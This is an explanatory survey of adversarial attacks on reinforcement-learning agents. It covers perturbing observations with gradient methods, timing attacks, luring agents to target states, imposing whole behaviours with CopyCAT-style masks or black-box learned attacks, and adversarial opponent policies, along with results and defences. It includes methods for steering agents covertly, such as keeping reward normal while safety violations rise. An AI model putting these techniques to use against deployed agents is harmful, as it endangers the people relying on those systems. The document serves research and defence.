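# How AI agents respond when an adversary manipulates their perception

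## How an AI agent's perception can be manipulated

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or software that steers a car or drone. Its actions depend on the inputs it receives through sensors and data feeds, so someone who can alter those inputs can alter its behaviour without changing the program. Researchers first tested this on game-playing agents in 2017 and found it easy to make them play badly. Predicting what a manipulated agent will do instead is harder.

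### Observation, policy and reward

The Atari game Pong is a convenient example because it is simple. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses the ball loses the point. The agent controls one paddle. Its *observation*, the input it receives from the game, is typically the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to brightness values between 0 and 1. It gets four images because a single one does not show which way the ball is moving. The game accepts six actions, but Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked them by hand and found that each one moves the paddle up, moves it down or leaves it in place.

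The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In the agents discussed here, it is a neural network, which performs many simple arithmetic steps using numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, such as 70% up, 20% down and 10% stay, and the agent picks an action at random using those probabilities.

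The agent's weights are learned through *reinforcement learning*. The agent plays many games and receives a number called a reward, which in Pong is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole game. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, so the total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The attacks discussed here happen after training, when the weights no longer change.

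The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) formally distinguishes the true state of the world from an agent's observation of it. The policy receives only the observation. In Pong, for example, the policy can compute its move from an image that shows the ball in the wrong place, while the ball's true position is unaffected.

### Where the attacker can intervene

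The most direct way to manipulate an agent's perception is to change data inside the system, between the sensor and the policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two versions of this to known security attacks. In the first, the attacker intercepts data in transit and can read the true values before changing them. The second resembles spoofing a GPS receiver or a LiDAR (a laser range-finder), where the attacker shifts the reading without seeing the original. Most laboratory work still assumes some access of this kind. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the adversary intercepts sensor data before the policy runs and may change it only by a limited amount.

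An attacker can also change objects in the scene without tampering with the electronics, for instance by putting black and white stickers on a road sign. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists this attack in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, judge sticker-like patches easier to carry out than other changes to the observation, because only a small part of the view has to change. They also expect a patch to do less damage than an equally strong change spread over the whole view, though nobody had compared the two when they wrote.

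In the third kind of attack, an opponent who shares the environment with the victim behaves in ways that the victim handles badly. The opponent doesn't need to tamper with the victim's sensors or surroundings. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. Standen and colleagues rate this kind of attack as the most feasible but also the least effective.

These routes differ in how precisely the attacker can set the numbers that the policy receives. An attacker who edits the data stream can choose every pixel. One who uses a sticker must account for distance, angle and light, and an opponent in a game can make only the moves the game allows. Researchers developed the field's mathematics around the attacker with the most precise control.

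### A small change in the right direction

A *perturbation* is a change $\eta$ that the attacker adds to an observation $x$, so that the policy receives $x + \eta$. Researchers normally cap its size:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

No single value in the observation may change by more than $\epsilon$. This limit makes the change hard for a human or a filter to notice. It also keeps the experiment meaningful, because without it an attacker could substitute a different picture, and we would expect the agent to act on that picture.

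Within the cap, the attacker has to decide which way to push each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to do this for image classifiers, the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel, and the sign of that entry shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. In a single step, the method moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of how large its entry is.

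A game doesn't specify the correct action in each situation, so an attack on a policy has no correct label $y$ to start from. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the trained policy performs well and treated its favoured action as the correct one. The assumption has persisted, and *Gimitest* (2026), a toolkit for testing policies, still explains the method this way. With the favoured action as $y$, the formula pushes the policy away from that action but doesn't determine which action replaces it.

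Tiny changes to an observation can be enough to change an agent's action because their effects add up. The Pong observation has $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ values. Suppose that, for one frame, the policy decides between up and down by a weighted sum of those values, that every weight has size 0.1, and that the sum favours up by 2. The standard conversion to probabilities turns that lead into an 88% chance of up. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, changing one value shifts the sum by only $0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$. But the attacker changes every value in the direction that favours down, so the shifts add up to $28{,}224 \times 0.0001 \approx 2.8$. The sum now favours down by 0.8, and the chance of up drops to about 31%.

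Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Its typical effect on the sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so here it shifts the sum by about 0.017, which is 168 times less. In practice, Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected their Pong agent, while perturbations from the fast gradient sign method ruined its play at far lower levels.

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the shift as $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the cap on the change to each input, $m$ is the average size of the weights, and $n$ is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even if the cap stays fixed. They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. That explanation is probably too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found markedly more bending along the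 direction that the method picks than along random directions. Real networks do more than add up their inputs, though the arithmetic still shows how many small changes can combine.

Huang and colleagues also tried capping the total change across the whole observation, which allows large changes to a few pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the total is about 28 units, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. At one moment in a game of Pong, the most effective change within this limit was to draw a fake ball below the real one. A person looking at the screen would see how this attack works, whereas a perturbation spread thinly over every pixel doesn't look like anything recognizable.

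### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the victim model's weights to compute the gradient. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the weights and knows everything else about the system. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but says that studying it tests a system against the worst possible adversary. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. NIST calls everything in between *gray-box*, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its weights.

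Papers use the term "black-box" loosely. The black-box attackers in Huang and colleagues could use the same game simulator the victim was trained in. In one variant they also knew the network's design, which would make them gray-box attackers on NIST's scale. The adversary in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has much less access. It cannot query the policy, see the agents' actions or rewards, or use the training environment, but it knows the number of agents and the range of values their observations can take.

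An attacker who lacks access to the victim's weights usually trains a substitute model on the same task, computes perturbations against it, and feeds them to the victim. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) does this with proxy agents that learn to imitate the victims' behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks, despite the two networks' different weights, to the fact that models trained on the same task end up responding to similar features of the input. The perturbation only has to be large enough and point in roughly the same direction as the victim's gradient.

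In a test on image classifiers, researchers perturbed images to fool one network, then showed them to two models of other types. On images that both the original network and the other model got wrong, one of the other models gave the same wrong answer as the original 84.6% of the time. The other, whose internal structure was least like the original's, did so 54.3% of the time. So an attack that also fools another model may cause a different mistake from the one the attacker saw on their own copy. This matters a lot to an attacker who needs to know how the victim will fail, but hardly at all to one who only wants it to fail.

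### From four Atari games to the present

Research on these attacks began with 2017 experiments by Huang and colleagues, who trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. They perturbed what the agents observed and averaged the scores over ten games. In many cases, a perturbation of size $\epsilon = 0.001$ was enough to cut the average score by at least half. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, were generally more vulnerable than the others. Attacks were weaker when they were computed on a substitute model instead of the target agent, and weaker still when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered scores substantially in most games.

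A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004, so the attacked frame is identical to the original when saved in that format. An attacker could not make this change through the camera, because the conversion to 8 bits would erase it. The attacker would have to insert it later, after the agent's software has converted the image to more precise numbers.

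The experiments also measured scores, but a score is weak evidence of how an agent behaved. An agent whose score has halved may have stopped moving, moved at random, or played carefully against a ball that was not there.

A survey by Wu and colleagues sorts attacks by what the attacker changes: the state of the environment and the agent's view of it, the reward, the action, or the model itself. Most attacks fall in the first group, and attacks on observations are among the most studied. The survey reports that perturbations built against one training algorithm often work on agents trained with another, though sometimes only if the attacker strikes more often. Among the open problems it describes, changes in light and viewpoint weaken attacks in the physical world, researchers lack a common way to compare results, and an attack may take many steps to show its effect. *ARB4WM* (2026) also notes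 that effects can develop over time, since an agent's error, unlike a classifier's, changes the situation in which it must act next.

### What an attacker may fail to predict

How much an attack lowers an agent's score depends on both the attack and the agent. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, ran three standard white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the agent, against six agents. They measured how much of its normal score each agent kept when changes to its observations were limited to sizes from 0 to 0.05. An agent landing a simulated spacecraft kept 97% of its score under the fast gradient sign method but only 59% under a version that repeats the step ten times. This agent's observation has just eight numbers, so the accumulation of thousands of tiny changes cannot fully explain why attacks work. A highway-driving agent kept 100% of its score under every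 attack. Its score was also unchanged under every defence, including some that distort the observation considerably, possibly because the agent made little use of its observations. A poorly trained lander even scored better under attack than without it. An attacker who had to work from a substitute model would know less about whether an attack would succeed.

When a perturbation stops an agent from taking the action it favoured, the action that replaces it depends on fine details of the network. Kos and Song mapped this for a single Pong frame by changing the image in two directions, one along the crafted perturbation and one random, and colouring each point by the action the policy chose most often there. The map was fragmented, with patches of different actions close together, even after they merged the duplicate actions. Retraining the agent on noisy or perturbed frames seemed to fragment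 it further. An attacker whose perturbation is slightly off may therefore get "down" where he expected "stay".

The same wrong action can lose a point or have no effect, depending on when the agent takes it. Kos and Song found that perturbing about 120 frames per game did far more harm when they chose moments at which the agent was close to scoring than when they perturbed a similar number at regular intervals. In more complicated environments, the consequences can be nearly impossible to trace. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) changed the starting angle of a simulated walking figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees. Although neither the policy nor the physics involved any randomness, the runs diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed widely.

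Young and Pugeault measure sensitivity to small changes with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. A small difference between two runs changes roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, so it grows when $\lambda$ is positive. With a controller that did nothing, $\lambda$ was zero in every environment they tried. With trained policies, it was positive for the walking and running tasks, so the instability came from the learned policy. Simple tasks such as balancing a pole stayed stable under two of the three training algorithms. Young and Pugeault changed the simulated figure's actual position, and only once, whereas an attacker on perception changes what the policy receives and can do so at every step. The result should still carry over, because a changed input can alter the policy's action, and one altered action is enough to shift the figure's position.

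### Erratic behaviour and unforeseen behaviour

People call an agent unpredictable in two senses. One is that its behaviour is erratic, so anyone watching can see that something is wrong. In an example from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), undefended agents "move erratically" under the fast gradient sign method and reach one of four goals, while agents trained on perturbed observations reach all four in the same episode.

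An agent's behaviour can also be steady but unexpected. If an attacker kept a fake ball on the Pong screen and the agent followed it, the paddle would move smoothly and with apparent purpose to the wrong place. The usual measurements can miss this kind of failure. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts it as an advantage of an attack if the agents keep collecting their normal reward while their safety violations rise, because the attack is then harder to notice. Young and Pugeault similarly warn that a policy whose score hardly varies can still move unpredictably.

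An attack can surprise either the attacker or the agent's owner. The attacker knows what input he is sending but may not know the network that receives it, while the owner can run the network on any input but does not know which ones an attacker will choose. Owners can also misjudge their own defences. One defence that Mohan and colleagues tested replaces suspicious observations with the last one that seemed clean. A second highway-driving agent lost nothing under attack without this defence, but kept only about 16% of its normal score with it switched on.

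Much of this uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and little comes from the network itself. Once training is over and the weights are frozen, the same input, including anything the agent remembers, always produces the same output. A DQN agent will choose the same action each time. An agent with a stochastic policy will assign the same probabilities each time, though the action it samples may vary. A white-box attacker can therefore calculate the victim's response to an observation before sending it, and an owner who has recorded what the policy received can calculate it afterwards. A black-box attacker faces the same fixed policy but has to guess how it responds.

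An attacker who has stolen the weights would still need an accurate simulator and the walking figure's exact position at the moment of the attack to predict the figure's path. With an error of a few ten-thousandths of a degree in that position, the attacker could correctly compute the first wrong step but not where the figure would be fifty steps later.

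## Targeted and untargeted attacks on what an agent observes

An *untargeted* attack aims only to stop the victim from acting well, while a *targeted* attack aims at a particular action, destination or way of behaving. For example, an attacker who wants a walking figure to go through a particular door needs to know where it would be fifty steps later, but an attacker who only wants it to fall over does not. In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) describe the same distinction for image classifiers, where an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose.

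### The two objectives

Write $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $x$, and $a^*$ for the action it favours. An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this action least likely:

$$\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \pi(a^* \mid x + \eta)$$

A targeted attacker picks an action $a^\dagger$ and looks for the perturbation that makes it most likely:

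$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \pi(a^\dagger \mid x + \eta)$$

The fast gradient sign method works for both kinds of attack, with $-\log \pi(a \mid x)$ as the loss for an action $a$. An untargeted attacker uses it as before, to raise the loss for $a^*$. A targeted attacker uses it to lower the loss for $a^\dagger$ by moving each pixel against the gradient of that loss, so $\eta = -\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, a^\dagger))$.

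If the agent has only two actions, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same objective, because making one action less likely makes the other more likely. With three or more actions, the untargeted objective doesn't specify which of the other actions should become more likely. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) describe the untargeted attacker as preventing the agent's preferred action and "hoping for it to take the worst".

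### Hold, withdraw or fire

Suppose an armed sentry robot sees a person approach a gate. Its policy holds with probability 0.90, withdraws with probability 0.07 and fires with probability 0.03. An untargeted attack alters the image to lower the probability of holding to 0.10, leaving 0.90 for the other two actions. If they keep their old proportions of 7 to 3, the probability of withdrawing rises to 0.63 and that of firing to 0.27. The robot is then nine times as likely to fire, even though the attack was not designed to make it fire.

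The proportions need not stay the same. The network computes a score for each action, and the standard conversion makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. How withdrawing and firing split the remainder depends on the difference between their scores, and a perturbation that lowers the score for holding may well change that difference too. Here are three possible results of an attack that cuts holding to 0.10:

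| | Hold | Withdraw | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The other two scores keep their distance | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Firing gains 2 on withdrawing | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Withdrawing gains 2 on firing | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

All three results are equally good under the untargeted objective. An agent that always takes its most probable action would fire in one of them and withdraw in the other two.

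The gradient favors the runner-up, withdrawing. A small rise in the score for withdrawing adds 0.07 times that rise to the loss, compared with 0.03 times for firing. But the attacker can change only pixels, and the score for firing may respond to them more strongly. If it responds three times as strongly as the score for withdrawing, its contribution becomes $3 \times 0.03 = 0.09$, which exceeds 0.07. The actual split between the two actions therefore depends on the network's weights.

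An attacker who wants to get a sentry out of the way without a shooting has to choose an attack that makes the sentry withdraw, because an untargeted attack could make it fire instead.

### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues' original attack perturbed every frame. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues argued that this is wasteful and makes the attack easier to detect.

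An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to search. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut. At each step they computed the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

For DQN agents, the researchers first converted the estimated future rewards into probabilities. They attacked only when $c$, the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions, reached a threshold $\beta$, so a higher threshold meant fewer attacks. They reasoned that a well-trained agent has a strong preference when its choice matters. In their Pong example, the gap was small at step 25, and a perturbation there did not affect the score. The gap was large at step 84, when the ball was about to drop from the top of the screen. A perturbation there changed the agent's move from up to down,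 and it missed the ball.

Across five Atari games, this *strategically timed attack* did as much damage as attacking every step, while perturbing 25% of steps on average. The attacker needs the policy's output at every step to compute the gap, and white-box access to craft the perturbation.

The attack is meant only to lower the score, but each perturbation has a target. Lin and colleagues always pushed the agent towards the action it had ranked last. For the sentry, that action is firing, and the gap between holding and firing is $0.90 - 0.03 = 0.87$. An attacker who used this method only to make the sentry perform badly would therefore steer it towards firing at the moments when it most strongly preferred to hold.

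### Luring an agent to a chosen state

A targeted attacker may care less about any single action than about where the agent ends up, such as a car stopped at a certain junction. Lin and colleagues called their method for this the *enchanting attack*. It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker plans. A separate model, trained on video of the game, predicts what the screen will show after a given sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens come closest to the target, and samples again around those. After several rounds, the best sequence becomes the plan.
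2. The attacker perturbs the current observation so that the agent will take the first action in the plan.
3. The agent acts, and the attacker observes the new state of the game.
4. The attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the new state.

Lin and colleagues generated target states automatically instead of choosing them by hand. They saved the game, played random actions for a set number of steps, and recorded the resulting state. They then restored the saved game and tried to lure the agent to that state. They counted an attempt as a success if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the target screen.

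Lin and colleagues' abstract gives a success rate of over 70%. The attack reached that rate in three of the five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q*bert), for targets fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which they attribute to several enemies appearing at random and making the next screens hard to predict. If they are right, the attack was limited by the attacker's ability to predict the game, not by the victim's resistance to perturbation. The 70% figure is also a generous measure of control, because two screens from the same game share most of their background, and the paper does not report how often an unattacked agent ended up equally close to the target.

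Replanning matters because small failures add up. Suppose the attacker fixes a plan of 40 steps and the agent takes each intended action with probability 0.95, independently. The agent then completes the plan with probability $0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$. By step 14 it has more likely than not taken at least one wrong action, which leaves it in a state the rest of the plan was not designed for. For a fixed plan to work 70% of the time, the agent would have to take the intended action with a probability of about 99.1% at every step.

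An attacker who replans can recover from a wrong move as long as the target is still within reach, but he has to see what the agent did, or at least where it is now, after every step. Without that feedback, an attacker who can inject false data may still wreck the agent's performance, but he can steer it to a target only by luck.

### The best attack as a planning problem

Lin and colleagues' methods are heuristics, and neither is guaranteed to find the most damaging attack. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sought to replace such heuristics with attacks that are optimal for a stated objective. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to attackers who can also change the state of the world or the victim's actions or rewards.

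The idea is that a victim with a fixed policy is, from the attacker's side, just another part of the environment. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, except that his "action" is the false observation $\hat{o}$ he sends. If the world is in state $s$, the chance that it moves to state $s'$ is

$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s, \hat{o}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{o}) \, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

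Here $\pi(a \mid \hat{o})$ is the chance that the victim takes action $a$ after seeing $\hat{o}$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the action leads from the true state $s$ to $s'$.

The attacker also needs its own reward. To do as much damage as possible, it uses the negative of the victim's reward. To impose a behaviour, it gives itself one point whenever the victim takes the action that a target policy would take. Standard planning algorithms can find the best attack for either aim. Because these algorithms account for future steps, the resulting attack may let the victim take a harmless action now if that sets up a disastrous one later.

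McMahan and colleagues prove that the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, including the number of possible observations. This makes it feasible for small, discrete problems. But each observation in Pong has 28,224 values with 256 possible brightness levels each, so there are $256^{28{,}224}$ possible observations, and an attacker has to approximate.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows how the environment responds to every action and how the victim responds to every observation the attacker is allowed to send. An attacker without that knowledge can learn an attack by trial and error, but this takes many episodes of practice against the same policy. During the attack, the attacker must track the state of the environment as it changes. If the owner retrains the victim, the attacker has to solve the problem again.

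Even under these assumptions, the solution is only the best attack available, and planning won't make the sentry withdraw if no permitted observation makes it likely to.

### When the best attack is to do nothing

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world to show how an untargeted attack can miss the worst outcome. One square ends the game with a reward of +1 and another ends it with −1. Both routes pass through the same intermediate square, where the agent has to move right. An attacker who disrupts the agent's preferred action at every step pushes the agent away from that move, and so away from the −1 square as well. The most damaging attack lets the agent move right, then misleads it into the −1 square.

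Qiaoben and colleagues' attack has two stages. The attacker first trains a separate agent in the victim's environment to get the lowest possible reward, then perturbs the victim's observations so that its action probabilities match that agent's as closely as possible. The attacker must therefore be able to train in the environment and have access to the gradients of the victim's network. Researchers have also used a two-step attack against a team of StarCraft agents.

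Tests of the two-stage attack used simulated robots and Atari games. A four-legged robot that scored about 5,861 without an attack scored 1,648 under the strongest untargeted attack and −841 under the two-stage attack. A DQN agent playing Space Invaders fell from 509 points to about 80 under the strongest untargeted attack and to zero under the two-stage attack. In Pong, the two-stage attack could not lower the score further, because an untargeted attack already made the DQN agent lose every point.

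A targeted attack is stronger than an untargeted one only if its target is well chosen. Qiaoben and colleagues conclude more broadly that targeted attacks are much stronger, but one of the older targeted attacks they tested picks its target actions using estimates of future reward, and it did less damage than an untargeted attack on all four simulated robots. The four-legged robot, for example, still scored 5,071 under this targeted attack. The two-stage attacker instead finds its target by learning what ruins the score.

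### Imposing a whole behaviour on game-playing agents

The bad agent in the two-stage attack is an example of a target policy, a rule that gives the attacker's preferred action in every situation. A target policy doesn't have to be bad. Hussenot and colleagues introduced *CopyCAT* to make one policy follow another, and they suggest that an attacker could use such a method to steer an autonomous vehicle wherever they liked.

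Their method computes the perturbations in advance. The attacker records 10,000 observations while watching the victim play. For each action, he then computes a single pattern, or mask, that makes the victim take that action when added to almost any frame. During the game, the target policy takes the screen as input and outputs an action, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the latest frame. He leaves the three earlier frames in the agent's memory unchanged and computes no gradients during play.

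The victims were DQN agents, and the target policy came from Rainbow, a stronger algorithm, in three games where Rainbow scores higher. A successful attack would therefore, unusually, make the victim play better. With large enough masks, the victim took the intended action more than 99% of the time, and its score rose to the level of the target policy. Together, these results are good evidence that the victim behaved like the target policy, though equal scores alone wouldn't prove it.

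Partial control was much less useful. At one setting the victim took the intended action 85% of the time, yet its score never reached that of the target policy. A targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, restricted to the latest frame, induced the intended action up to about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and also failed to reproduce the target policy's behaviour. Measuring only how often single actions changed would therefore overstate the success of both attacks.

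The masks that worked reliably had a limit of at least 0.04 on the change to each pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about ten brightness steps in an 8-bit image, so these perturbations could survive conversion to 8 bits, which would erase Huang and colleagues' smallest ones.

*CopyCAT* also shows a case where an attacker doesn't need feedback. One mask makes the agent do nothing, so an attacker who wanted only that could add it to every frame without looking at the game. The attacker needs feedback when the action they want from the agent depends on the situation.

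The attacker has to read the victim's weights to compute the masks, but doesn't need to change anything inside the agent. Hussenot and colleagues also tried a version without the weights. They trained four substitute agents with the victim's algorithm, computed 100 candidate masks for each action, and sent test inputs to the victim to see which masks worked best. This attack was effective but weaker, and they call the results preliminary. They expect targeted perturbations to transfer poorly between agents, because two policies trained in the same way may still have different boundaries between actions.

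### Imposing a behaviour without the weights

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, say that earlier attacks of this kind all needed white-box access, including a more recent one that learns the desired behaviour from preferences and uses three separate optimisation procedures. Their attack needs only recordings of the desired behaviour, which the attacker can make by performing the task a few times.

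The attacker then trains two networks. One alters the victim's observations, and the other tries to distinguish the victim's resulting behaviour from the behaviour in the recordings. The first network earns a reward when the second fails. As in McMahan and colleagues' analysis, the victim is part of the environment, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient through it. He sees the victim's inputs and actions in the black-box version, but only the inputs in what Yamabe and colleagues call the "no-box" version, where he judges the behaviour by how the situation changes from one step to the next. The name "no-box" is a little misleading, because he still has to practise by feeding the victim false observations and watching what follows.

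They tested the attack on simulated robot arms by trying to make each arm do the opposite of its training, such as opening a window when it had learned to close one. The attacker could change each reading by up to 0.3 of its standard deviation. The scores below measure how well the arm did the attacker's task, averaged over 50 episodes:

| Task the attacker wants | Arm trained for this task | Black-box attack | No-box attack | Random noise |
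|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 947 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 566 | 557 | 322 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 4,626 | 1,069 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,556 | 1,445 | 841 |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 3,316 | 3,041 | 897 |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 3,031 | 2,718 | 1,372 |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,631 | 4,627 | 1,865 |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 4,268 | 4,193 | 1,426 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 2,043 | 1,906 | 589 |
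| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 391 |

The attacker could make a robot arm close a drawer or press a handle almost as well as an arm trained to do it, but could hardly make one open a window. Attackers with more knowledge, including some with full access to the weights, also failed to do so. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the failures to how far the desired behaviour was from the victim's own. An attacker who manipulates perception can only induce actions that the victim would take after some observation within the permitted range. If none of those observations leads to the movements that open a window, the attack cannot succeed.

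Looking ahead also helped the attacker more than knowing the victim's weights. Yamabe and colleagues compared their method with a white-box attack that, at each step, searched for the perturbation that would bring the victim's action closest to the target policy's. The white-box attack did worse on all ten tasks and scored only 1,666 on closing the window. It treated each step separately and often couldn't force the right action within the perturbation limit. An attacker that has learned from whole episodes can favour perturbations that lead to situations where the victim is easier to control.

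In another experiment, they trained simulated walking and hopping robots to perform only moderately well, as an owner might limit a vehicle's speed for safety. The attack then made the robots perform better than they had been trained to. A one-legged hopper's score rose from 1,405 to 3,198, so an owner watching only for falling scores would have missed the attack.

Defences designed to protect an agent's score may not prevent this kind of control. After the arm was trained against attacks that lower its score, an attacker trying to make it close the window still scored up to 4,270 points, compared with 4,505 without any defence. Training the policy to react less to small changes in its input cut the attacker's score to 485. Yamabe and colleagues prove that an attacker's gain is limited by how much such changes can shift the policy's action probabilities, with shifts early in an episode counting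 most. However, one version of this training that almost completely stopped attackers from making an arm close a drawer also made the arm much worse at its own task.

The attack was also less effective when the agent received images instead of a short list of readings, and according to Yamabe and colleagues, the known ways around this require access to the agent's network weights. *CopyCAT* worked on images, but its full version had that access. Imposing a behaviour on an agent that sees through a camera, without access to its network, is therefore harder than either result suggests. Researchers have also tried to make robots driven by vision-language models take chosen actions, and the same question of access arises there.

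*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a more recent attack that doesn't require seeing the victim's weights or sending it trial inputs. The attacker starts with recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim. He uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints, and tests candidate perturbations on these. But at every control step, he still has to read the victim's current observation and replace it before the victim acts.

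## Opponents that cause failure by how they behave

A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's cameras record by choosing where to stand and how to move, but can't rewrite the camera data. Similarly, an attacker in a financial market can place orders that show up in a rival program's data feed but can't alter anyone else's orders. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make a trained agent fail through this kind of influence alone. Their attacker controls one body in a world it shares with the victim, whose sensors work normally and report accurately.

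An *adversarial policy* is behavior an opponent learns that makes the victim fail because of what the victim observes. An opponent can also win by playing well or by blocking the victim, so experimenters have to rule out those explanations.

### A two-player game with one learner

The victims here have fixed policies, so unlike players in most two-player games, they can't learn to counter a strategy that works against them. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

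The attacker can treat a victim with a fixed policy as part of the environment, as in McMahan and colleagues' analysis of false observations. This turns the two-player game into a one-player learning problem. Here, the attacker acts by moving his own body instead of giving the victim false observations. He can't read the victim's weights, but he can play against the victim as often as he likes and learn by trial and error.

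### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that earlier researchers had trained by *self-play*, in which agents learn by playing against old versions of their opponents. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

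In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time. The best of five trained adversaries won 86% of episodes without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay contorted, and the runner fell over without being touched.

That trick can't work in Sumo, where a robot loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

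### Blinding the victim

To check that the adversary was winning through what the runner observed, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner. It had the same policy, but they replaced its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game. The table gives the blocker's share of wins in You Shall Not Pass:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
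|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

The masked runner, which could not see the adversary, beat it 99% of the time. Blinding the runner would not have helped if the adversary had been physically blocking the way. The result also shows that the adversary is a poor blocker.

Against an adversarial blocker, these runners did much worse when they could see the opponent's position, whereas an ideal reasoner is never worse off, on average, for having more true information. Ignoring the opponent's position is not a general remedy, because the masked runner lost far more often to a normal blocker. One possible defence is to ignore an input only when it looks wrong.

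### Whether strangeness is enough

A robot writhing on the floor is *off-distribution* for the runner, meaning unlike anything in its training. Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently odd opponent would have the same effect, using two that had learned nothing. One moved at random and the other exerted no force. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo.

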